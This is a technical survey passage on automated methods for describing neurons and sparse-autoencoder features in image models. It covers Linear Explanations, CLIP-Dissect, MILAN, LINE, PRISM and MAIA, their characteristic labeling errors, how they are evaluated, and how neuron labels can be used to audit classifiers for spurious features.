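Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a sum of concepts with weights, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It finds the sum in four steps:

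1. **Concept labels.** For every probing image and concept, it records the probability that the image shows the concept. One version takes this from the dataset's own labels, including broader categories such as "mammal". The other uses SigLIP and a list of about 8,400 words, with SigLIP's scores adjusted to agree with ImageNet's labels. Unlike the softmax in CLIP-Dissect, this treats each concept separately, so one image can show several with high probability.
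2. **Split.** It uses 70% of the images to fit the description, 10% to decide how long it should be and 20% to test it.
3. **Sparse fit.** It looks for weights that predict the neuron's activation on all the fitting images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. **Shortening.** The sparse fit alone did not reliably get down to about five concepts. A second search therefore starts from nothing and considers the ten concepts with the highest weights. It adds the one that helps most, and continues as long as each addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02, up to ten concepts. It then refits the weights.

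This takes about four seconds per neuron on one GPU, after SigLIP has spent half an hour processing the images.

To predict an activation, one multiplies each concept's probability by its weight and adds the results. Here is "3 × dog + 2 × cat" on five images, with invented probabilities and activations:

| Image | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Predicted activation | Real activation |
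|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 3.2 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| dog and cat | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 3.4 |
| fox | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.9 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97. With "dog" alone it would be 0.92, mainly because that label predicts almost no activation for the cat. The largest error is on the picture with both animals. A weighted sum predicts a higher activation for two concepts together than for either alone, but a neuron may respond to a dog and a cat together about as strongly as to a dog alone.

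### Simulation with images

The table is a small simulation. Researchers first used simulation to score descriptions of neurons in language models, with GPT-4 predicting the activations. Oikarinen and Weng replaced GPT-4 with SigLIP, which needs to process each image only once, so they could test every description on all 10,000 held-out ImageNet images instead of a few.

Linear Explanations was tested with a different SigLIP model from the one used to write its descriptions, because a single model could misunderstand a concept in the same way both times and give it a good score. Two models of the same family may still share mistakes, so the test was repeated with a CLIP model. For the last block of ResNet-50, the score of Linear Explanations fell from 0.38 to 0.30, and that of CLIP-Dissect from 0.19 to 0.17. Using two SigLIP models had raised the score of Linear Explanations, but this did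 not explain its lead over CLIP-Dissect.

The second score, ablation scoring, replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's loss changes on each image. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the predictions are no better than using the neuron's average activation everywhere. In the last block of ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and MILAN 0.014. Even the best method recovers only a small part of the neuron effects that motivated it. Oikarinen and Weng think better descriptions and simulators would help, but they attribute much of the difficulty to neurons that have no simple description.

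### What extra concepts add

Linear Explanations differs from CLIP-Dissect in both fitting all the images and allowing several concepts. In a 2025 study by Oikarinen and colleagues, crowd workers ranked the one-concept version of Linear Explanations first. The study also scored that version by simulation, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two differences. The scores for full descriptions come from the 2024 paper.

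| Network and layer | CLIP-Dissect, one label | Linear Explanations, one concept | Linear Explanations, full | Average concepts in the full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B-16, MLP in layer 11 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.8 |

In the vision transformer, most of the improvement comes from choosing a better single concept, and adding more concepts raises the correlation only from 0.30 to 0.35. In ResNet-50, most of the improvement comes from adding concepts. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the transformer's neurons tend to be either easy to describe or very hard, and in both cases the search stops early. With the full method, a few transformer neurons reached correlations above 0.9, but no neuron in the convolutional networks did.

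Length has a price. For one randomly selected neuron in the last block of ResNet-50, the description is

2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44

The constant at the end applies to every image. A lemur is also a mammal, so the predicted activation for a photograph of one is 2.92, compared with 1.63 for an espresso, 0.80 for a dog and 0.44 for a car. This description is much more informative than CLIP-Dissect's label, "madagascar". But the reader has to notice that two of the concepts overlap and add up the terms to learn that an espresso should activate the neuron about twice as much as a dog. Oikarinen and colleagues add that longer descriptions cost more to test, since someone must label the images for each concept. They had people judge only one-concept descriptions, so all the evidence for the longer ones comes from SigLIP and CLIP.

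### Two topics in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) found such neurons in image classifiers, along with many that follow abstract but coherent concepts. Their method would describe a polysemantic neuron with a formula like "cat OR dog".

A polysemantic neuron's topics can appear at different activation levels or together among its strongest images, and the two cases call for different remedies. Neuron 136 is an example of the first, so a system that looks only at the strongest images cannot find the dogs, however good its captions are. The neuron for dog faces and cupcakes in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* is an example of the second, so MILAN could have named the cupcakes that it left out. Someone who relied on that description could not explain a high activation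 on a photograph of a bakery.

It isn't always clear whether a neuron's topics are unrelated. For another neuron in ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's label is "aquarium", Network Dissection's is "screen", and MILAN's description is "digital signs and fire signs". The main terms in the linear description are "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium", "darkness" and "digital clock". The neuron may have only one topic, bright things against a dark background, although it looks as if it has several. A weighted list of terms can't express that topic unless the word list it draws on contains a suitable phrase.

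### One formula for each band

Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas cover only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that moving this threshold changes the labels and favors some kinds of label over others, which supports the claim that different activation levels correspond to different things.

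Their method sorts all of a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, five by default, each covering a range of values. For each range, it marks the image positions with activations in that range and searches for the formula whose labelled regions overlap best with those positions, measured by IoU. For neuron 136, the result might be "snow OR ski" for the top range and "dog" for a lower one. Testing every formula for every range would take too long, so the method uses a quick estimate that never falls below the true IoU to skip formulas that cannot have the highest IoU.

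Each formula has up to three concepts, so a neuron can get up to 15. Oikarinen and Weng object that so many concepts, interacting in complicated ways, are hard to understand. The extra length also did not improve accuracy in the 2025 simulation test. The 15-concept version scored 0.15 on ResNet-50, less than CLIP-Dissect with one label, and 0.06 on ViT-B-16. Part of the reason is that the labels come from Broden, which lacks many of the animal species that neurons in the late layers of ImageNet models respond to. The ViT-B-16 result is also unfair to the method, which needs a map of where in the image a neuron activates.

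La Rosa and colleagues warn that a longer formula can raise IoU artificially. Joining concepts with "OR" lets a formula pick up scattered positions that have little in common. They therefore recommend reporting several measures, including the share of a range's activations that the formula covers and the share of the concept's regions that fall in that range.

### Several labels from the strongest images

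When a neuron's strongest images show several topics, a system can return several labels. Bai and colleagues adapted Describe-and-Dissect to keep its top few candidate labels instead of only the best one. The adapted version drops any label that nearly duplicates a better one (CLIP similarity above 0.81).

The examples from Bai and colleagues mostly show several aspects of one pattern. A neuron in layer 2 of ResNet-50, for instance, gets labels for polka dots, for metal textures and for the black-and-white coloring of both. Neurons that respond to unrelated topics are harder to label, because every candidate label is GPT-3.5's summary of what most of the captions share. If nine captions mention dogs and six mention cupcakes, the summary may name only the dogs or use a vague term that covers both. Bai and colleagues report one such vague label, "patterned items", for a neuron in layer 3 that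 was polysemantic or had no clear pattern.

Sorting the examples before summarizing them avoids this difficulty. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does so for language models:

1. It samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, spread evenly over that range.
2. A language model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
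3. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

Every neuron gets five descriptions, even if it responds to only one topic. Lower average similarity between the descriptions indicates a more polysemantic neuron. For one neuron, nearly all five mention units of time.

PRISM's evaluation adapts CoSy's AUC to text. It gives a language feature either the score of its best description or the average score of all five. The last column gives the score of an earlier method that writes one description. That method is GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models.

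| Model and units | Best of five | Average of five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse-autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, sparse-autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM's score has an advantage over GPT-Explain's because it counts the best of five descriptions instead of a single one. In a control experiment, the researchers assigned GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions of other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, the same as GPT-Explain's real descriptions. PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.85, so at least one of the five usually captures something real, but its average description is no better than GPT-Explain's.

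The same procedure could work for images, with CLIP embeddings in place of text embeddings. It would probably put dog faces and cupcakes in different groups before any model wrote a description, but it would not help much with neuron 136 if the dogs lie below the top 1%.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these remedies make the description more complicated. Another approach is to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, because each feature should respond to one thing. If it does, a single label written from its strongest images may be enough, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues expect agents to do better on such features.

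PRISM's results support the first half of the argument better than the second. Across all the layers tested, the five descriptions of a Gemma Scope feature were more alike than those of units in the other models, as one would expect if each feature has one topic. But the table shows that descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features scored worse than descriptions of neurons. The neurons and features come from different models, so differences between the models may account for some of the gap. The AUC formula may also penalize rarely active features, because it gives no credit for ties, and a feature that is inactive on both a generated text and a control text produces a tie. This could explain an average below 0.5.

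For images, the most direct evidence comes from Chiaburu and colleagues. Besides the two features they gave to people, they had Gemma describe features from three kinds of sparse autoencoder, trained on three image models and three datasets, and predict the features' activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations.

Scores depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, never scored above 0.17. MP autoencoders, which select features one after another, scored between 0.28 and 0.43, although they kept far fewer features active. A separate score, based on how similar the images behind each feature are, did not correlate with how well the descriptions predicted activations. So a short description may not capture a feature even when its images look alike.

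Low scores here don't prove that the features are polysemantic, because a caption that omits the relevant detail lowers the score of a correct description. The test images, half strongly activating and half random, also leave out most of the middle of the activation range, where a description based on the strongest images is most likely to fail. Chiaburu and colleagues did not score ordinary neurons in the same way, so their results cannot show whether the strongest images represent a feature better than they represent a neuron. Testing this would require describing the neurons and features of one layer from their strongest images, then checking both sets of descriptions against the full range of activations.

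## What other mistakes do the descriptions make?

Polysemantic neurons and weak activations cause only some of the errors. A system can also misname a pattern that a person would easily recognize, or give a confident label to a neuron that follows no pattern.

### Noodles, athletes and color patterns

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* sets three of MILAN's failures beside what people wrote for the same neurons:

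| Neuron | Person | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layer 5, neuron 239 | "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects" | "noodle dishes" |
| DINO, layer 8, neuron 72 | "the crowd" | "athletes" |
| BigGAN, layer 1, neuron 486 | "sea life" | "similar color patterns" |

The images for the AlexNet neuron include brass instruments, which MILAN misidentified as noodles. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization to visual concepts that were new to MILAN. But the person's description suggests that the neuron doesn't respond specifically to brass instruments either. If the images share only a yellow or green color, real noodles might activate the neuron too. Pictures of noodles, a yellow parrot and a silver trumpet would help test this. If the noodles and the parrot activate the neuron and the trumpet doesn't, both "noodle dishes" and "brass instruments"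 are too narrow.

For the DINO neuron, MILAN described the context instead of the highlighted region. Its masks should prevent this, but MILAN applies them only after ResNet101 has processed the whole image. In the deeper layers, the features at each position already contain information about the surroundings, so the features under a mask on the spectators can still indicate a sports event. This is probably why the description mentions athletes. Testing the neuron on images of a concert crowd and of an athlete alone on an empty track would expose the mistake.

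Methods that use whole images are more likely to name the scene instead of the object a neuron responds to. In one of the last layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect gave some of the most interpretable neurons labels such as "kitchens" and "highways". Oikarinen and Weng found this interesting because the network was trained only to recognize object classes. The neurons may respond to scenes, but a neuron that responds to stoves could also get the label "kitchens".

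MILAN gives vague descriptions when its training annotations don't cover a concept, as it did for the BigGAN neuron. Similarly, a version that had learned only from ImageNet networks described a neuron for buses as "vehicles", which is true but too general. "Similar color patterns" is worse, because it describes a relation between the 15 images and not a property of any one of them. Nobody could decide whether a single new photograph fits it, so the description fails any test that involves predicting activations.

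### Turtles or snakes?

Labels that are too narrow are harder to notice because they look precise. For neuron 1703 in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues list three labels, each with an AUC of 0.99: "terrapin" from LINE, "python" from CLIP-Dissect and "turtle" from INVERT.

LINE's scoreboard suggests that each label covers only part of what the neuron responds to. Pictures of terrapins produced an average activation of 2.85, boa constrictors 2.82 and snakes 2.15. The neuron seems to respond to both turtles and snakes, and perhaps to scales in general. Each system had to choose a single label, and AUC on generated images cannot penalize a label for being incomplete.

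The runner-up therefore provides a simple check. If pictures of it activate the neuron almost as strongly as pictures of the winner, and the winning label excludes it, the label is too narrow. By this check, LINE's label "hen" for neuron 64 in the last layer of DINOv3 is also doubtful. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider it more precise than CLIP-Dissect's "chicken", but pictures of a feather boa reached 1.36, against 1.48 for hens. Finding a better label is harder. "Feathers" is the obvious candidate, but its pictures reached only 0.26.

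### When the right word is missing

The list a system starts from may not contain a suitable word. This probably happened with neuron 1364 in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. CLIP-Dissect, which had 20,000 words available, labeled it "bathroom", with an AUC of 0.97. LINE labeled it "miniskirt", with an AUC of 0.88, and ranked "washbasin" a close second. "Miniskirt" and "washbasin" are ImageNet class names, but "bathroom" is not. None of the proposals from LINE's language model scored higher than those two.

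Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for 25% of neurons on average, and up to 44% in one setting, LINE's best label was one proposed by the language model, not one of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. These figures probably overstate how often the list lacked a necessary word. In one case, the new label "marsh bird species" scored 2.27, only slightly higher than the 2.24 for the class name "dowitcher", a wading bird. The new labels also barely improved the correlation with activations on real photographs. The figures do not apply to CLIP-Dissect, whose list is much longer, at 20,000 words.

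In a further experiment, the search made up for only part of the vocabulary missing from a poor starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the list to a random tenth of its size and labeled 50 neurons in each network. The language model then supplied up to 58% of the winning labels. The mean activation difference fell by between a fifth and a third in every network, for example from 5.63 to 3.74 in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. AUC fell by no more than 0.06, which they interpret as robustness, but it was already near its maximum.

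A method can also choose the wrong word when the right one is in its concept set. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on 267 output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, all for classes whose names appear in Broden's labels. With those labels as the concept set, CLIP-Dissect chose the exact class name for 58% of the neurons, and Network Dissection for 44%.

Researchers could also delete an output neuron's correct class name from the list of candidate words, label the neuron again and see whether the score drops. If it hardly changes, users can't tell from the score when the correct word is missing.

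### Objects in place of colors

CLIP-Dissect labels a neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 "zebra", but the neuron cannot detect zebras. Neurons in this layer compute each value from a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, which is only large enough to show an edge or a fine stripe.

The same error recurs in the first block of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect labeled four neurons there "snorkeling", but MILAN described three of them as responding to blue or green objects. CLIP-Dissect labeled another neuron "zebra", while MILAN described it as "spots of the color white". These errors occur because CLIP scores the whole photograph. The photographs with the most blue in them are often underwater scenes, which match "snorkeling" very well. The word list isn't the cause, since it includes colors and patterns. CLIP-Dissect labeled other neurons in this block "stripes", "green" and "purple".

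For a first-layer neuron in ResNet-152 that probably responds to blue, Oikarinen and Weng note that human annotators also mistook the color for an underwater scene. Asking people to rate how well a description fits the neuron's most activating images therefore cannot reveal the error. CLIP-Dissect's labels got their best ratings in the first layer, and some of those labels may be wrong in this way. Showing the neuron a plain blue square or a gray version of an underwater photograph would be a better test.

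Descriptions can also mistake a color for an object in late layers. LINE gave the label "cab" to a late neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. LINE's second-ranked label was "rapeseed", a plant with yellow flowers, and CLIP-Dissect labeled the neuron "yellow". "Cab" had an AUC of 0.57, little better than chance, against 0.84 for "yellow". LINE had scored its label on only five generated pictures, and the cabs in them may all have been yellow. Testing the neuron on pictures of a black cab and a lemon would show whether it responds to the vehicle or the color.

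An object label can have a high AUC in an early layer and still be wrong. For example, a neuron that responds to yellow would also respond strongly to pictures of rapeseed. This affects how to read the early-layer results of Zaigrajew and colleagues, who found that LINE was the only one of four methods whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer they tested, including the earliest. They conclude that LINE's search makes up for a starting list full of objects, but some of its high-scoring labels could still be objects that merely share a color with what the neuron detects.

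The broader finding that early layers respond to simple patterns doesn't depend on the labels. Dorszewski and colleagues used ICNet, a network trained on human ratings, to estimate the visual complexity of the five images that most strongly activated each neuron in their vision transformers. Average complexity rose from the early layers to the late ones, except in DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers and dipped before rising again.

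### Neurons with no clear meaning

CLIP-Dissect always returns a label. It labeled one neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 "music", although neither MILAN nor the human annotators could find a clear concept for it. LINE's instructions likewise require the language model to produce exactly one new concept in each round, and don't let it report that the scoreboard makes no sense.

A cutoff can replace some of these answers with "no label". Oikarinen and Weng set theirs at 0.16 because labels above it had an average human rating of 0.75 out of 1. Labels below it still averaged 0.53. The cutoff therefore removes many labels that people would accept and keeps some that they would reject.

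The number of labels kept depends heavily on the cutoff. In ResNet-50, the cutoff of 0.16 removes 22% of the labels, while the layer-average cutoff of Dorszewski and colleagues removes more than half. Even their stricter cutoff kept labels such as "slashdot" (a technology website), "firefox" and "aaa" in the vision transformers. Of the 1,450 different words it kept, 204 were abstract words, names or words that fitted no category, although each of these groups accounted for less than 5% of the labeled neurons in any layer.

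A better cutoff would account for chance. A researcher could shuffle a neuron's activations among the probing images, label the shuffled version in the usual way, and repeat this many times. The shuffled activations follow no pattern, so their scores show how well the best of 20,000 words fits by luck. If the real neuron's label scores no higher, the neuron should get no label.

Some units may have no short description that people would agree on. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using sparse-autoencoder features from the last layers of six vision transformers. Two of the transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labeled images, and the other four were widely used general-purpose models. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image optimized to activate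 it. In one task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In another, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
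| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 | **3.68** |

In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they agreed least about what those features were and were worst at locating them. Agreement is the average similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a sentence-embedding model. The study gives no chance level for agreement, so a value like 0.43 is hard to interpret on its own. If people can be confidently wrong after looking at nine photographs and heatmaps, a fluent sentence from a language model is no evidence that a feature has a clear meaning. The study did not test automated labels or ordinary neurons, though.

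In their results, descriptions fitted the images better in models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions. The rank correlation was 0.99, but it rests on only six data points, one per model. If the pattern also holds for individual features, a system could treat a heatmap that spreads over the whole image as a reason not to describe the feature.

A badly designed test can hide the problem. In an older procedure, participants see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have had to guess, but they chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still use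 the weak examples to work out what the unit did not respond to and eliminate the wrong answer. Tests in which people use a label to tell strongly activating images from others may have the same flaw.

### When the label changes and the neuron does not

The choice of probing images can change a large share of the labels. CLIP-Dissect labeled 95.0% of ResNet-50's output neurons correctly with the ImageNet images and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, so at least 49% of the neurons must have received different labels. Replacing ImageNet with Broden must have changed at least about 25% of the labels. Using ImageNet and Broden together gave 95.4% accuracy, about the same as ImageNet alone. Output neurons are easy to label, so the labels of hidden neurons may well be less stable.

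Systems that use language models also add randomness to the descriptions. The examples that Zaigrajew and colleagues publish include two neurons twice, once as a channel of ResNet-50's last block and once as an output of the pooling layer that averages the channel. The activations are identical, so these are in effect repeated runs. LINE chose the same labels both times, "rapeseed" and "miniskirt", but the language model's summaries changed, from "long shape" to "seed shape" for the first neuron.

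The two stable labels are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because both are ImageNet class names, which LINE ranks on the same photographs in every run. LINE also reuses the same random seeds whenever it generates pictures of the same concept. These choices make a run easier to reproduce but hide how much the result depends on the particular pictures. Labels that the language model invents are probably less stable, but two neurons are too few to measure the difference.

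Different systems can also disagree about the same unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with *DEXTER*, the gradient-based system, on five features that matter for the class "daisy" in a ResNet-50. *DEXTER* labeled four of them "daisy" and one "flower", while LINE labeled them "sulphur-crested cockatoo", "ground beetle", "spiny", "daisy" and "tick spider". Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the two systems' labels for this class and two similar ones as strongly aligned, but only one label matches for the daisy features.

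Part of the instability arises because the scores of rare concepts are imprecise, so two such labels can easily swap places. A researcher can measure the instability by resampling: drawing a new probing dataset of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and labeling the neuron again. Suppose a hundred such runs produce "spaniel" 55 times, "dog" 35 times and "sofa" 10 times. Reporting "spaniel or dog" would be more honest than reporting "spaniel", because the pair covers 90% of the runs.

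Resampling cannot reveal a neuron's response to something missing from the whole probing dataset, such as snakes. The only way to detect such a response is to use images from another source.

### What better models can fix

Better multimodal models should make fewer recognition errors, such as mistaking brass instruments for noodles or describing images of sea life only as "similar color patterns". Models that write their own descriptions also depend less on a preset list of words.

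Some evidence suggests that a stronger language model or image generator alone helps little. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran Describe-and-Dissect with GPT-3.5, which they consider more powerful than LINE's Llama 3.1 8B. Describe-and-Dissect still had a lower AUC than LINE in all six networks, although LINE's search favors that score. Replacing LINE's image generator with FLUX.1 also did not significantly raise the activations of LINE's best labels (p = 0.80), although the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse.

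The other errors come from the procedure. If all the strongest images show blue water, even a perfect captioner cannot tell whether the neuron responds to the blue or to the water. If a neuron responds to both turtles and snakes but the captioner sees only turtles, it will not mention snakes. The system needs new images to distinguish these possibilities. Some neurons have no clear meaning, and if the instructions demand a label for them, a better model would probably write a more convincing wrong answer, so the instructions should allow "no clear pattern" as an answer.

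## Can neuron labels reveal spurious features in an image classifier?

If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a classifier can do well by recognizing grass, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Neuron labels can help to find such shortcuts because anyone can search them as text. A full audit has five steps:

1. Describe every neuron in the layers of interest.
2. Search the descriptions for things that should not affect the decision, such as "grass" or "printed text".
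3. Check that the classifier uses those neurons.
4. Intervene, for example by deleting the neurons or by retraining the classifier without them.
5. Measure accuracy on images where the spurious feature is absent or goes with the wrong class.

Some published audits stop after the second step.

### From activation to decision

A label says which images activate a neuron. Whether the decision depends on the neuron is a separate matter. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for each class:

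score of class c = Σₖ w_cₖ · aₖ + b_c

Here aₖ is the activation of neuron k, w_cₖ is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. Suppose a photograph of a cow produces an activation of 5 in a "grass" neuron and 1 in a "horns" neuron, and their weights for "cow" are 0.02 and 0.9. The grass neuron adds 0.1 to the score and the horns neuron adds 0.9, although the grass neuron is five times as active. If the grass weight were 0.5, the grass neuron would add 2.5 and dominate the score.

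An auditor can read these weights only for neurons that feed the last layer directly. Earlier neurons affect the class scores through other layers, so the auditor has to delete them, or change the image, and see how the prediction changes.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. In this invented example, 95% of the cow photographs in the test set show grass:

| | Cows on grass | Cows elsewhere | All cows |
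|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| Grass neurons deleted | 94% | 80% | 93.3% |

The deletion doubles accuracy on cows away from grass but lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points, so someone who looked only at the last column would undo the repair. The deletion also removes useful evidence, since grass is a decent sign of a cow in most photographs.

### Faces in models trained on blurred photographs

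In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether models trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred for privacy still develop neurons for faces. They used MILAN, which describes a neuron with a phrase based on the 15 images that activate it most strongly.

They compared 12 classifiers trained on the blurred version with models trained on ordinary ImageNet, describing the same units in each. They then inspected by hand every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They used only unblurred images for this inspection, so a neuron in a blurred-data model had the chance to respond to real faces.

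The ordinary models had 213 identified face neurons and the models trained on blurred images had 142, so blurring reduced the number by only about a third. Several of the remaining neurons seemed to prefer female faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively.

The manual check matters because a keyword can match the wrong neuron. For example, a person described one AlexNet neuron in another experiment as "heads and balloons", while MILAN described it as "faces of things". The check cannot find neurons that MILAN described without any of the five words, such as a face neuron labeled "people". Both counts are therefore probably too low, and comparing them is fair only if MILAN misses about the same share of neurons in each group of models.

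In this audit, Hernandez and colleagues searched for face neurons but did not test whether those neurons affect the predicted classes. Many ImageNet classes are animals or objects for which a face would be of little use. The neurons still matter for privacy, because someone could reuse the model for a task that involves faces. The evidence about gender and ethnicity is weaker because it rests on the few images that activate each neuron most strongly. Testing it would take a set of photographs balanced across the groups.

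### Deleting neurons that respond to printed text

The second experiment covers all five steps. Hernandez and colleagues deliberately built a classifier with a shortcut. It imitates a known weakness of models trained on images and text, which may classify an apple as an iPod if it has "iPod" written on it.

The training set had ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. Half of the training images had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner. All 1,000 test images had a random class name printed on them, which was usually wrong. A ResNet18 trained from scratch on this data classified 58.8% of these test images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the text.

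MILAN described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers deleted each of these 300 neurons individually and measured how much accuracy fell on a validation set made up of a held-out tenth of the training data. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose individual deletion had reduced accuracy the least.

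| Neurons deleted | Accuracy on misleading test images |
|---|---|
| none | 58.8% |
| 8 text neurons | 61.9% |
| 13 text neurons | 63.7% |
| neurons with any description, ranked in the same way | less than 1 point above the original |

The last row is the important control. It shows that the gain came from the descriptions and not from pruning as such.

The main result, for 13 deleted neurons, is too optimistic for practical use because that number was chosen using the misleading test images, which an auditor would rarely have. Stopping just before validation accuracy began its permanent decline would have meant deleting 8 neurons and closing 3.1 points of the 11.1-point accuracy gap between the two kinds of test image.

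The order of deletion probably limited the gain. The validation images came from the training data, so about half of them had the correct class name printed on them. Deleting a neuron that the classifier relies on to read those names would lower validation accuracy, so the procedure would rank that neuron as important. It may therefore have kept the neurons most responsible for the shortcut the longest. Ranking the neurons on images without printed names would avoid this.

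Deletion can also damage useful behavior. MILAN described a neuron in AlexNet as "red colored object with text", and a person described it as "red-orange text and objects". A search for "text" would select such a neuron, and deleting it would also remove a response to red. After the eighth deletion, validation accuracy declined and did not recover, but the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from losing the shortcut, which helps on the validation images, and how much came from losing something the classifier needed.

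It is also unclear how many of the 300 neurons exist because of the printed names. Hernandez and colleagues take this number as confirmation that the classifier devotes substantial capacity to the printed names. They could have tested this by training the same network on the same photographs without printed names and counting its text neurons.

### Searching thousands of descriptions

A short list of keywords misses synonyms, and thousands of descriptions are too many to read carefully, so *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model for the search. The paper describes singular vectors, which are directions in a model's weights, instead of neurons. It uses five concepts to describe each of 4,096 vectors in the last four layers of a CLIP model (ViT-L/14). GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how strongly a vector's five concepts relate to "background" or "location", and the method switches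 off every vector rated 3 or higher. This is meant to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs for testing sensitivity to backgrounds.

A language model can recognize that "bamboo grove" names a background, which a search for the word "background" would miss. But the method removes directions that score 3 or higher, and 3 is the middle of the scale, so it also removes directions with mixed content. A direction described by "duck", "feathers", "lake", "reeds" and "pond" would probably score at least 3, and removing it would discard some of the information a bird classifier needs.

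*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes a way to check whether a classifier uses a suspected cue without deleting anything. The researcher sorts the images by how strongly they show the cue, then compares the classifier's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. If the classifier is equally accurate on cows with the most grass and cows with the least, the researcher can drop grass from the list of suspected cues. A difference is harder to interpret, because photographs of cows without grass may also be darker or show only part of the animal.

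The same paper suggests automating the search itself by having a program flag a feature as spurious if most of the pixels that matter to it lie outside the object. This rule would catch grass behind a cow but miss a word printed across the cow's side or a classifier's reliance on the cow's color. The paper presents both forms of automation as ways to save labor and argues that human involvement is a strength because it makes the process more transparent.

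### Choosing neurons that recognize the dog

An auditor can keep the trustworthy neurons instead of deleting the suspicious ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this with MAIA, their agent that generates and edits images to test its guesses about a neuron, on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed usually appears against a particular kind of background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures.

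The last layer before the output has 512 neurons. The experiment had three stages:

1. A logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero picked the 50 most informative neurons, using the training data with its biased pairings.
2. MAIA investigated each of the 50 and chose those that responded to a single breed whatever the background. It chose 22. The only dataset images available to it came from the biased validation set.
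3. The researchers trained a new classifier on those 22 neurons alone, again with the biased data.

The table compares the result with other ways of choosing neurons. "Balanced data" means that breed and background were uncorrelated in the images used for fitting.

| Neurons in the classifier | Number | Data for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 512 | biased | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | 50 | biased | 77.9% |
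| 22 most informative | 22 | biased | 75.7% |
| random choice from the 50 | 22 | biased | 70.5% ± 5 |
| chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | biased | 78.6% |
| chosen with GPT-4V in MILAN's place | 23 | biased | 69.0% |
| chosen by MAIA | 22 | biased | **83.7%** |
| all, with the penalty tuned | 147 | balanced | 83.0% |
| 22 most informative | 22 | balanced | 86.5% |

A classifier using the neurons MAIA chose performed nearly as well as classifiers fitted with balanced data, which MAIA never had. Choosing neurons from descriptions of the images that activated them most hardly improved on using all 50, and with GPT-4V it did no better than choosing at random. This is probably because those images came from the biased data and show a breed with its usual background, whereas MAIA can generate the same breed against other backgrounds.

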